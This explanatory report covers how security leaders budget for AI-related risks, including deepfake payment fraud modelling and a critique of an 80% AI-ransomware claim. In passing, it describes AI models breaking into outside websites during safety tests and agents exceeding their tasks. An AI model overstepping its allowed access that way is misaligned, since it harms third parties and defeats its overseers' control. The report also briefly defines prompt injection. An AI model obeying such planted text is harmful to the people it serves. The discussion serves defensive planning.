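# Allocating security investment across AI risks amid polarised public debate

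## What security teams must decide, and why the public debate makes it harder

An organisation's security team protects its computer systems, data and payments against theft, sabotage and accident. The chief information security officer (CISO) leads the team and each year has to divide its budget among more threats than it can cover. A growing number of those threats involve artificial intelligence. Criminals can use AI models to write convincing messages or find flaws in software, and companies have connected their own AI systems to email, code and customer records. The CISO has to allocate the money while people who follow the subject still disagree sharply about how much these threats matter. Some laboratories, officials and security firms warn of attacks on a scale no company has yet faced, while others think most of the claimed danger is marketing.

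### What the money buys

A control is any measure that makes an attack or a failure less likely or less damaging, such as a second login step, a backup, or a phone call before a large payment goes out. Most controls need people to run them, so wages take the largest share of the budget. *What are the Top Security Budget Spend Priorities?* (2025), from IANS, a research firm that surveys security executives every year, put staff at 39% of spending, software at 29% and outsourcing at 12%, proportions that had barely changed in five years. By the 2026 survey, software had risen to 35%, two points behind staff, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*.

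Security budgets vary widely with company size. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that IANS found budgets of about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less, and of more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), produced for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations in critical sectors. The median organisation spent €1.5 million on security, which accounted for about 9% of IT budgets.

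Security teams can reallocate little of this spending. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current and former CISOs in the United States for *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*. One, from a regulated industry, said that senior leadership first funds compliance (meeting laws and industry standards) and contractual agreements, and that a CISO who then gets extra money to manage risk is "doing a good job". The typical participant had to meet four standards. In the European survey, 70% of organisations named compliance as the main driver of their security investment, though this figure doesn't show how much of the money went to compliance. Compliance spending can also improve protection; 35% of respondents credited the past year's investment with faster or more accurate detection of incidents.

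In a $10 million security budget with the 2026 proportions, about $3.7 million pays staff and $3.5 million pays for software, and most of both carries over from the year before. Average growth of 5% adds $500,000. The CISO can allocate that increase, plus whatever becomes available when a software contract ends or staff move to other work. At more than half of the organisations IANS surveyed in 2026, the budget stayed flat or shrank, so there was no new money to allocate.

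### Expected loss and deep uncertainty

The textbook way to divide a security budget uses expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event in a given period multiplied by its cost. A control is worth buying if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, one of whom did not want to take a claim like "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years to his board and doubted that it would persuade anyone. The claim can still be used to value a control. The expected loss is $4 million over the five years, or $800,000 a year, so a control that halved the probability would be worth up to $400,000 a year.

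The 20% is hard to establish. Only a few of those 40 executives used a return-on-investment figure to rank their projects, and the later interviews by Ruth and colleagues suggest practice has not changed much. Twelve of the 16 CISOs kept a list of risks scored for likelihood and impact, but the scores were subjective, and participants said there was no "magic formula" for the judgment.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A bank with ten years of card-fraud records faces risk from card fraud in Knight's sense. When somebody will break the encryption on its archives is a matter of uncertainty, because the bank has no such records from which to estimate it.

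Deep uncertainty involves more than missing probabilities. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016), drawing on 2003 work by Robert Lempert and colleagues, applies the term when the people making a decision are unsure or divided about what belongs to the system they are dealing with, which results matter and how much, and how likely the uncertain inputs are. Two directors may disagree, for example, about whether a national power failure is the company's problem at all, and incident data would not settle that. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) argues that decision-makers have good reason to trust their forecasts of technology and society less than they once did. Methods for deep uncertainty are designed to find plans that hold up across many scenarios, whereas the expected-loss calculation finds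 the best plan under one set of probabilities.

### Four kinds of AI-related risk

"AI risk" in a budget meeting can mean at least four different things.

- Attackers who use AI. They write better lures with it, or find a vulnerability (a flaw in software) faster. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders in 2026, and 89% of companies reported AI-enabled attacks in the past year, 35% of them with significant financial or operational impact. Those numbers deserve some suspicion, since a victim usually sees the message or the break-in and has to guess at the tool behind it.
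- Attacks on the organisation's own AI systems. One example is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows the outsider's instructions. Fewer than 20% of BCG's respondents had adopted any means of detecting it.
- AI agents that exceed their task. An agent is a model that acts through tools, by reading mail, running code or changing files, and it can do damage with no attacker involved. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue*, from August 2026, mentions models from Anthropic and Meta that broke into outside websites during safety tests. Only 23% of BCG's respondents had applied monitoring or logging to their agents.
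- AI progress that weakens shared foundations, above all encryption. Here a company can lose protection without anyone having singled it out, and it cannot repair the foundation by itself. It can only prepare to move to a replacement.

Different AI risks call for different purchases. Faster software updates help against an attacker with an AI model but do nothing about an agent with too many permissions. The risks also differ in how easily they can be measured. Fraud leaves a ledger entry, whereas the weakening of a cipher may leave no trace until somebody announces it. CISOs also buy AI tools for defence, and surveys often conflate this spending with AI risks.

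### From a capability to a loss

Five steps separate the news that an AI model can do something dangerous from a company's financial loss: the capability exists, attackers can get it, they use it, the attack succeeds, and the victim loses money. Suppose a laboratory announces that its newest model found a vulnerability in a common mail server and wrote a working exploit (a method of abusing the flaw). The chain might look like this for one company and one criminal group over one year. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the previous step has happened.

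| Step | In the example | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capability exists | The model writes a working exploit | 1 |
| Attackers can get it | The group gains access to a model this good | 0.5 |
| They use it | The group aims it at this company | 0.4 |
| The attack succeeds | The server still lacks the patch (the update that removes the flaw) | 0.1 |
| The victim loses money | The intruders reach something valuable before anyone stops them | 0.5 |

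The product is 0.01. If the loss would be $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year.

People who raise the alarm tend to argue from the top row that companies will be hit because the model can do this. Those who dismiss the danger tend to cite the bottom row, arguing that there is nothing to pay for because no company has reported such a loss. The laboratory's announcement is excellent evidence for the top row but gives the CISO very little information about the other four. The absence of losses is weak evidence in the first months, when criminals may not yet have a comparable model, but it gets stronger with every year that they have one and losses remain absent.

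The company's own spending affects almost only the last two rows. Faster patching lowers the fourth number, while backups and separated networks lower either the fifth or the size of the loss. Part of the public debate is therefore irrelevant to what the company buys. In the European survey, 28% of organisations took more than three months to patch critical vulnerabilities, and a server left unpatched that long is exposed to a human with an exploit as well as to an AI system.

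A stronger argument for alarm concerns the number of campaigns, which the table leaves out because it describes one group running one campaign. If AI makes attacks cheap, there will be more campaigns. Ten independent campaigns, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss, carry a nearly 10% chance of at least one loss. A team's expected loss would then be ten times that of a single campaign, even if every number in the table stayed the same.

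### Who speaks, and what they gain

Laboratories usually know most about the top row, because they build the models and work with them before release. They also gain from warning of danger, because calling a model dangerous advertises that it is powerful, and because they now sell defence too. BCG found that CISOs preferred the developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) to every other type of supplier for security tools with AI built in, with established security platforms close behind.

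Security vendors see real attacks on their customers' networks, and they profit when customers worry. Jones quotes IANS researchers telling their clients that vendors were "racing to monetize the AI hype". Sceptical researchers often have no product to sell, but their reputations improve when a prediction they doubted fails, and they do not bear the losses if a company follows their advice and is harmed. Some sceptics are vendors themselves. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that the "AI easy button" the laboratories offer does not exist.

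A minister may lose office for keeping quiet before a real attack but loses little by warning of one that never comes, and journalists need readers. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) describes how these pressures combined in November 2024. British outlets reported that the minister Pat McFadden would warn a NATO conference that Putin was ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks. McFadden did say in the speech that Russia could turn off the lights for millions, but he was speaking about the war in Ukraine. Chatham House could not tell whether he had softened the text after criticism or the press had misjudged it.

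CISOs have a personal interest too. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) notes that American CISOs who oversaw all seven AI security functions in the survey were twice as likely to get a raise above 10%. Companies may be rewarding the extra work, or fast-growing companies may be giving CISOs both more responsibility and larger raises. Either way, a CISO who tells the board that someone should be in charge of AI may benefit from taking on that role.

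News coverage influences the security budget mainly through the board. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, found that directors without expertise often ask superficial or reactive questions, such as "Could that happen to us?" after an incident in the news. Some boards without that expertise rely heavily on the CISO to coach them, even on how to oversee security. When these boards ask about a risk because of the public debate, they depend for the answer on the CISO, who is also asking them for funding.

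A claim can be true even when the speaker has a stake in it, but the stake is a reason to ask each speaker about what they can observe. A laboratory can show that a capability exists, incident responders can show that attackers have used it, and only victims and their insurers can show what the attacks cost.

### Whether loud warnings help

One argument for warning loudly is that companies need months to hire people, replace old systems or even apply patches, so a company that waits for recorded losses will start too late. There is also evidence that public alarm helps security teams get funding that calm argument does not. Moore and colleagues conducted their interviews soon after a widely reported breach at the health insurer Anthem, and 88% of participants had seen their security budgets rise. One, whose budget had nearly doubled, had never had a request refused and attributed this to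 "the hype". Five executives felt they lacked support from above. Their companies had suffered no recent trouble, and management saw no need to do more than the law required.

That was in 2015, and the effect may have worn off. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* that only 3% of respondents to the 2026 IANS survey named a major breach in their industry as the main reason for a budget increase, while 48% named greater business or operational risk. Even in 2015, money was not the tightest limit. Managers who pushed back on a request often doubted that the security team could hire and deliver fast enough to spend the money.

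Chatham House argues that spreading basic security measures, which remain unevenly adopted, would do more good than preparing for the worst case. Talk of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" dates from the early 1990s, and none of the predicted collapses has happened in the three decades since. Cyberattacks in Ukraine disabled power grids and communications for a time but did not bring down the whole system. Chatham House also argues that alarmist language draws attention away from ransomware, espionage and supply-chain attacks, and helps adversaries look as powerful as they want to.

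The argument from failed predictions is the weaker part of this case. It belongs to the bottom row of the table and was made in 2024, about attackers who did not have the models of 2026. The point about neglected basics does not depend on any forecast, and people on the alarmed side also accept it. Borrowing the most frightening headline for one budget round may also hurt the CISO personally by making the next round harder. Participants in the study by Ruth and colleagues limited what they asked for because they feared that leaders would dismiss them as "crying wolf".

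### What security leaders do

In 2024, security teams mostly held off on changing their budgets in response to AI threats. Computer Weekly's *CISOs not yet convinced to invest in AI* reports on a survey of ClubCISO, a community of security leaders, in which 63% rated the threat from AI cyberattacks high or critical and 62% felt unequipped to meet it, yet 77% had not changed their spending plans to account for it. Respondents considered ransomware, supply-chain attacks and software vulnerabilities bigger threats. In hindsight, this looks less complacent than it might, because AI attacks at the time were largely better phishing messages.

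By 2026 AI had become the most commonly named priority for new security spending. In a survey of about 500 American security executives by IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, 69% probably named AI as one of their priorities, although the press reported that they put it first. Respondents could evidently choose more than one area, since Muncaster reports that 51% named automation of security operations and 39% named identity and access management. The category was also "AI for security", which most naturally means AI tools for defenders. AI security tooling accounted for only 3% of the average budget.

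Total spending grew by 5% in 2026, after growing by 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025 (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). The share of CISOs with any budget increase fell from 62% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 (Turner, 2025, *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Hits Five-Year Low, Hiring Slows*), and then to 45% in 2026. Average growth therefore rose slightly in 2026 while slightly fewer companies increased their budgets. This hints that the new money is going to fewer companies, though a two-point change between surveys could be noise.

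Other surveys disagree about total budget growth. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), which surveyed 201 decision-makers at enterprises with more than 1,000 employees, also found growth of 5%, and 58% of its respondents said their budgets were insufficient for AI-related risks. BCG reported growth of 12% for 2025, three times the IANS figure for that year. Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, cannot explain the gap, because BCG did its fieldwork in March 2026, before the model was announced. More likely, BCG and IANS surveyed different kinds of companies.

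In August 2026 Axios described many security leaders at major companies as "flush with expanded budgets" but frozen by decision fatigue. They were debating whether to buy attack simulations, tools that discover vulnerabilities, penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions against itself) or bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Some had not yet settled what counts as AI risk. The account is plausible, but all four people it quotes work for companies that sell security, so they have reason to describe customers as well funded and slow to act. They advised security leaders to act before they have all the answers. Antani, one of the four, suggested starting with detection, incident response and the repair of known weaknesses.

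### Flush with money, or given none

A month later a trade publication carried the opposite claim, in *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI* (Alspach, 2026). Chris Schueler, head of the managed-security company Cyderes, said he had spent three months asking every CISO he met what budget they had received to secure AI, and "not one CISO" reported any additional money. Schueler also sells security, and he did not say how many CISOs he had asked.

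Both claims can be true, partly because they concern different spending. Axios wrote about budgets for defending against attackers who use AI, while Schueler asked about protecting the AI systems a company runs. A CISO who has just received $2 million for faster patching could truthfully answer "none" to Schueler's question.

They probably concern different companies as well. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* found that buyers at big companies were significantly raising their planned spending on systems that monitor employees' use of AI and on models that detect vulnerabilities. In the IANS survey, 71% of venture-backed companies increased their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones.

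Budget figures for AI also depend on bookkeeping. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* summarises a 2026 benchmark from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing body for retail and hospitality companies. Many respondents saw no meaningful effect of AI on total security spending, and others paid for AI work by moving existing money. AI work can therefore expand without the incremental budget that Schueler asked about. In the IANS figures in Lagonsin, about 70% of organisations that track AI as its own budget line or subcategory reported more AI funding, compared with 42% where AI sat inside the general security budget and 31% where the money came from IT, data or innovation budgets. The separate line may be a result of the higher funding rather than its cause, because a company that has decided to spend more on AI has a reason to create one.

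Timing may explain the rest. In *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026), Gary Brickhouse, CISO of the security firm GuidePoint, said that many executives are still working out what they want from AI and whether it pays. Until they know, he said, their security teams play "prevent defense", an American football term for guarding only against the worst outcome. He expects the funding to come in 2027, and 64% of respondents to the IANS survey also expect a larger security budget that year.

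## Setting a budget for deepfake payment fraud

Fraudsters have long posed as a boss or a supplier to ask for a transfer, and some now do it with deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or voices that imitate real people. Payment fraud leaves better financial records than the other AI-related risks in a security budget, because banks, police and insurers all count stolen money. If the expected-loss method works for any AI risk, it should therefore work for this one.

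### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The money was already gone when police received a report on 29 January, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) wrote.

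The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, reports that police believed the fraudsters had prerecorded the whole meeting using public video and audio of the CFO. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. They did not need to break into anything, and Arup said its internal systems were intact and its finances stable.

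The transfers averaged $1.7 million, and before any of them a phone call to the real CFO would probably have ended the fraud.

Hong Kong police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. In one, a gang used face-swapping software to take out loans worth HK$200,000. In another, a trading company lost nearly HK$4 million (about $510,000) after a half-hour video meeting with a fake CFO. Arup lost fifty times as much, so a budget based only on its loss would be based on an outlier.

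### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints that victims file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It includes 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate an email account, phone number or meeting identity to divert a payment. Losses from these complaints totalled $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Total losses were 10% higher than in 2024 but only 3% higher than in 2023. Of these complaints, 135 (0.5%) were labelled "AI related", with losses of $30.3 million (1% of the total).

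The label only means that the complaint mentions AI. Victims usually have to guess what tool the fraudster used, so the 1% is probably too low, and nobody knows by how much. Some victims may also blame AI for a call that a good human impersonator made. The wider total leaves out any victims who didn't file a complaint, and the business category includes home buyers who wired money to someone posing as a lawyer.

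UK Finance, the British banking trade body, publishes a narrower count in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. The report defines a "CEO scam" as one in which the criminal impersonates a senior official of the victim's organisation to get an urgent payment, which closely fits the Arup case. UK Finance's members recorded 197 of these scams in 2025, down from 461 in 2021. Losses from them fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million. Invoice and mandate scams, in which the criminal redirects a payment meant for a real supplier, cost £41.3 million, of which £28 million came from business accounts.

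So the official category closest to the Arup fraud shrank by more than half while deepfakes became easier to make. The decline counts against predictions of a surge in fake-boss scams, but it doesn't show that criminals have stopped trying, because UK Finance leaves out failed attempts. The organisation credits bank investment and customer education for the decline, which is plausible, though its members paid for both and so have an interest in saying they worked. The count also covers only payments authorised in the United Kingdom, so it would exclude Arup's transfers, which left from Hong Kong. Those transfers came to roughly £20 million, more than the British total for CEO scams in any year since 2020.

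Neither count gives a probability, because neither comes with the number of companies that could have been victims. Insurers know that number. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, and Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives its figures for 2025. The frequency of funds transfer fraud was 0.42%, 18% lower than the year before, and the average loss was $141,000. Multiplying the frequency by the average loss gives an expected loss of about $590 a year for an average policyholder.

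Insurance claims data also has gaps. Companies may not report losses smaller than their deductible, and insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants or make them improve their controls first. Trends also differ between insurers. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), based on more than 100,000 policy years, found that overall claim frequency rose by 7%, whereas Coalition's rose by 3%.

Both sides of the public debate could quote data from the insurer Resilience. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that Resilience traced none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to AI-specific methods such as prompt injection or the misuse of agents. Social engineering (tricking a person instead of a machine) caused 85.3% of incurred losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier. CFO Dive quotes Resilience as saying that attackers have used AI to sharpen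 social engineering "from emails to voice deepfakes". These statements are compatible because Resilience counts a cloned voice as social engineering, not as an AI-specific method. The 85.3% is a share of total losses, so it can rise because other losses fall.

### From ranges to a distribution of annual loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for turning figures like these into an estimate for one company. It splits risk into how often a loss event happens and how much each event costs. Frequency is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Cost includes the stolen money and later expenses such as legal and investigation fees. An analyst gives each factor a range, and a computer simulation combines the ranges.

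An invented engineering company has 34 offices, the number Fortune gives for Arup, and each can release payments. Social engineering was behind 71% of Coalition's transfer frauds, so an average policyholder has about a 0.3% chance of suffering a socially engineered transfer fraud in a year. If each office is as exposed as an average policyholder, the company can expect about 0.1 successful frauds a year, or one a decade. A large company's offices may be more attractive targets, but they may also have better controls. The security team therefore uses a range of 0.05 to 0.15 frauds a year and treats every value as equally likely.

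The team estimates the cost of a successful fraud from Coalition's average of $127,000 for this kind of fraud, the two Hong Kong cases and its own payment records. It is 90% confident that the cost would be between $75,000 and $7.5 million. Because fraud losses include a few very large ones, the team uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. This gives a median loss of $750,000 and a mean of $2 million.

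To simulate one year, the computer draws a frequency from the first range, uses it to draw a number of frauds (nearly always zero or one), draws a cost for each fraud and adds up the costs. It repeats this 100,000 times. The results settle close to these values:

| Measure | Annual loss |
| --- | --- |
| Most years (about 91 in 100) | $0 |
| Mean of all years | $200,000 |
| Loss exceeded in 5% of years | $730,000 |
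| Mean of the worst 5% of years | $3.7 million |

Hardly any simulated year has a loss near $200,000. The worst 5% of years account for over 90% of the mean, so a CISO who presents only the mean leaves out the losses that would worry a finance director most. The mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on lowering the risk, but the $3.7 million is more useful for deciding whether the company could absorb a bad year.

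The simulation is only as accurate as its ranges, and the top of the cost range matters most. Raising it from $7.5 million to $15 million would nearly double the mean annual loss, to about $390,000. Under the original range, a loss as large as Arup's would hit this company about once in 1,700 years. That rate could be right, since there are thousands of large companies and newspapers report the largest losses, but nobody has enough data on $25 million frauds to check it.

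### How much to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend when each extra dollar of protection buys less than the one before. Let L be the loss from a breach, v the probability of a breach with no extra spending, and z the extra spending. One of the functions they studied assumes that spending z lowers the probability to v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective the money is. The total expected cost is

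vL/(az + 1) + z.

This total is lowest where its derivative with respect to z, 1 − avL/(az + 1)², equals zero. That happens when (az + 1)² = avL, so at the best level of spending

az + 1 = √(avL).

For the invented company, L is $2 million and v is 0.1, treating 0.1 frauds a year as a 10% chance of one fraud a year. Suppose a is 0.00002 per dollar, so the first $50,000 spent halves the probability of fraud. Then avL is 4, its square root is 2, and the best spend is $50,000. This reduces the expected loss from $200,000 to $100,000, which brings the total cost, including the $50,000 spent, to $150,000.

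If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar doesn't pay for itself. With this value of a, a company should spend nothing extra until its expected loss passes $50,000 a year, and the expected loss of Coalition's average policyholder is far below that. But a small company can probably buy protection for less than this value of a implies, since a rule about phoning suppliers requires only a few calls a month.

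The public argument over deepfakes has a modest effect on this budget. If the alarmed side is right and AI doubles the probability of fraud to 0.2, the best spend rises to about $91,000. A company that believed the sceptics and stayed at $50,000 would then have a total expected cost of $250,000, compared with $233,000 at the best level. Being wrong about AI would cost it $17,000 a year on average, much less than it would lose by having no controls.

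Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for the two families of functions they examined, the best spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For v/(az + 1), the maximum is 25%, which the example reaches exactly. The 37% limit, which many people quote as a general rule for security budgets, depends on the assumptions that returns diminish smoothly from the first dollar, that the company makes one decision for one period, and that its spending does not change how attackers behave. It also depends on the company caring only about the average loss, so that a 10% chance of losing $2 million is no worse than a certain loss of $200,000.

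Kjell Hausken (2006) dropped the assumption that returns diminish from the first dollar. He considered, among others, an S-shaped function, in which early spending does little and protection improves quickly only after a threshold. A company may then have to choose between spending nothing and spending more than 37% of the expected loss. Jan Willemson (2006) found a function that met Gordon and Loeb's stated conditions but still justified spending half of the expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, the share approached 100%.

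For example, if every dollar removed an equal share of the risk until $150,000 had removed all of it, the invented company should spend the full $150,000, or 75% of its expected loss. Real purchases can look like this, because software is often sold at a single price and buying part of it gives no protection. The 37% figure is a reason to ask why a proposal is so expensive, but it shouldn't be used to reject one automatically.

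### Call-backs, second approvers and detectors

A call-back rule requires an employee who receives an unusual payment request, or a change of bank details, to phone the apparent sender on a number the company already had. A two-approver rule requires a second employee to release the payment. Both rules mainly take up staff time. If a call takes ten minutes and staff time costs $50 an hour, the invented company's $50,000 pays for 6,000 calls a year, or three to four a week in each office.

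Deepfake detectors estimate whether video or sound is synthetic. They would have to do better than people, whose average accuracy was about 56% across the 56 papers pooled in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024). The margin of error included 50%, the score from guessing. Detectors are less accurate outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested them on fakes that were circulating online in 2024. The standard accuracy score of open-source detectors was 50% lower on the videos and 48% lower on the audio than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match forensic specialists. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so a CISO should ask a vendor for results on fakes made in the past few months.

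When fakes are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the company holds 100,000 video calls a year, five of them with impostors, and buys a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls. It would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every five true ones, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Running the detector only on calls about payments would greatly reduce the false alarms. But once the company has identified those calls, it already knows which ones staff should follow up by phone to verify the request.

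A call-back lets the employee check whether the CFO asked for the money without having to spot a fake. The fraudster controls the mailbox or video meeting that carries the request, but usually not the CFO's own phone. The check works the same way whether the face on the screen is synthetic, an actor's or absent. In 52% of Coalition's transfer frauds, the criminals first got into a mailbox, and a video detector would have had nothing to examine. JPMorganChase also advises its clients to confirm unusual requests through a separate trusted channel.

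Hong Kong police also suggest asking the caller to turn their head and watching for faults in the picture. That would have exposed the Arup recording, which could not respond. The head-turn test is weaker than a call-back, because software that swaps faces live can follow the movement.

Procedural controls can also fail. The employee may look up the number in a supplier file that the fraudster has already changed, or skip the call because the "CFO" insisted on secrecy. A second approver who attended the same fake meeting might approve the transfer too, so that person should check the request independently. In 20% of the transfer frauds in Coalition's data, the criminals bypassed the company's staff and sent instructions directly to the bank. Those cases cost $218,000 on average, more than frauds that relied on deceiving an employee. The company also has to agree with its bank on how the bank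 will verify instructions.

Fast reporting helps when other controls have failed to stop a payment. The FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and stopped $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. These cases had a traceable payment and often a quick report, so the average victim can expect a lower rate. Coalition recovered some money in 32% of the transfer fraud cases it handled. Putting the bank's fraud line and the FBI's reporting address on one page costs nothing, and on these figures it may be the most cost-effective measure available.

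The invented company should therefore spend its first $50,000 on call-backs and independent approval. A detector might be worth buying later, for instance for a call centre that has to identify thousands of strangers by voice and can't phone each of them back.

### Passing on the worst years

Call-backs make fraud less likely, but the company could still lose several million dollars in a bad year. An insurer will take on some of that loss in return for a fixed premium. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a new employee who changed a supplier's bank details after receiving an email, without phoning the supplier. The company lost more than $100,000 and recovered nothing from the bank or the supplier. Its insurer reimbursed the loss because its cyber policy included a cybercrime endorsement (an added clause).

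The clause matters because insurers have not settled which kind of policy should cover deepfake fraud. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, lists five that might, from cyber liability to directors' and officers' insurance. Coalition and Chubb offer cover specifically for deepfake fraud. Before relying on any policy, a CISO should ask the insurer in writing whether, and up to what limit, it would pay if an employee willingly sent money after a fake video call, and whether it would still pay if the employee had skipped the call-back.

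Suppose the invented company bought a policy that covered the part of any fraud loss between $500,000 and $5 million. Under the simulation's ranges, the insurer would pay out about $100,000 a year on average, or about $50,000 if call-backs had halved the probability of a loss. The premium would be higher than that to cover the insurer's staff and profit, so the company would lose money on the policy on average. It might still be right to buy the policy as protection against a ruinous year, which Gordon and Loeb's formula treats no differently from a steady cost with the same average. Arup said the theft had not affected its financial stability, and a firm of that size could reasonably carry more of the risk itself than a small supplier could.

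### What makes this fraud measurable

A company that suffers one fraud every ten years would need decades of its own loss data to notice that call-backs had halved the rate. An insurer with 100,000 policyholders sees about 420 transfer frauds a year, and chance alone would move that number by roughly 5%. The 18% fall in Coalition's frequency is too large to be luck, but call-backs, better banks or a change in the customers could have caused it.

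A company can also limit its largest potential losses by capping transfers to new accounts, because a fraudster can steal only as much as the deceived employees are able to release. Arup's limit was evidently high enough for fraudsters to take HK$200 million in a week.

Most usefully, the team can test the control without waiting for a real attack, by sending staff fake payment requests and counting how many they would have paid. Suppose they approve 20 of 200 (10%) before the company spends $50,000 on call-backs, and 8 of 200 (4%) afterwards. Requests from colleagues differ from real attacks, so 4% is not the true success rate of an attack. But the drop from 10% to 4% gives the team a measured value of 0.00003 for *a*, replacing the guess of 0.00002. With the new value, the best spend under the formula falls from $50,000 to about $48,000.

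## Checking the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Victims and insurers can count these attacks and add up the costs, as they do with payment fraud. Counting how many of the attackers used AI is much harder, since victims rarely see the tools. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for estimating cyber risk, published it in April 2025.

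If AI did drive 80% of ransomware, a CISO might reasonably move money from ordinary ransomware defence to products built to stop AI-driven attacks. But MIT withdrew the paper containing that figure about six months after it came out.

### How the authors reached 80.83%

The full claim was that AI-using gangs had carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%. Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a gang they had labelled as AI-using, and they gave no rule for applying the label. If a gang had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, hundreds of its attacks could have been counted as AI attacks.

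The denominator is also a problem, because 2,811 is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten gangs in the paper's own list of top "AI associated" ransomware groups. The table below combines that list with the sources the paper cites for each gang it counted. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI | Source cited for the gang |
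| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | |
| Black Basta | 189 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Blog post by the security firm Darktrace |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Web page about one attack |
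| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Check Point report on a gang "powered by AI" |

The 80.83% figure is the share of the ten listed gangs' attacks that eight of them carried out. Attacks by gangs outside the list do not affect it. If the count had also included the other two gangs, Play and Medusa, as the list's title implies it should, the figure would have been 100%.

The four gangs with a CISA advisory carried out 1,707 of the attacks, three-quarters of the total attributed to AI. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). The page cited for Akira's attacks was a forecast for the following year. FunkSec has the most relevant source of the eight, but it was the smallest gang on the list.

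### The critics and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in late October 2025. He objected that it relabelled ordinary criminal operations as AI without evidence. For example, the paper stated that the gang REvil used AI to set its ransom demands, which Beaumont said no cited source supported. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher who tracks these gangs, complained that "used AI" seemed to cover any use of AI by a gang. He added that several of the named groups had died out before 2023.

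The paper's mention of defunct groups was embarrassing but did not affect the percentage. It cites REvil, Maze and Emotet as examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do, and none is among the ten gangs in the count. Both critics also said they knew from their own monitoring that many of the gangs did not use AI. That is hard to establish from outside, since a gang member can use a chatbot without leaving any trace in the malware. But the critics didn't need to prove it, because the paper needed evidence for its own claim.

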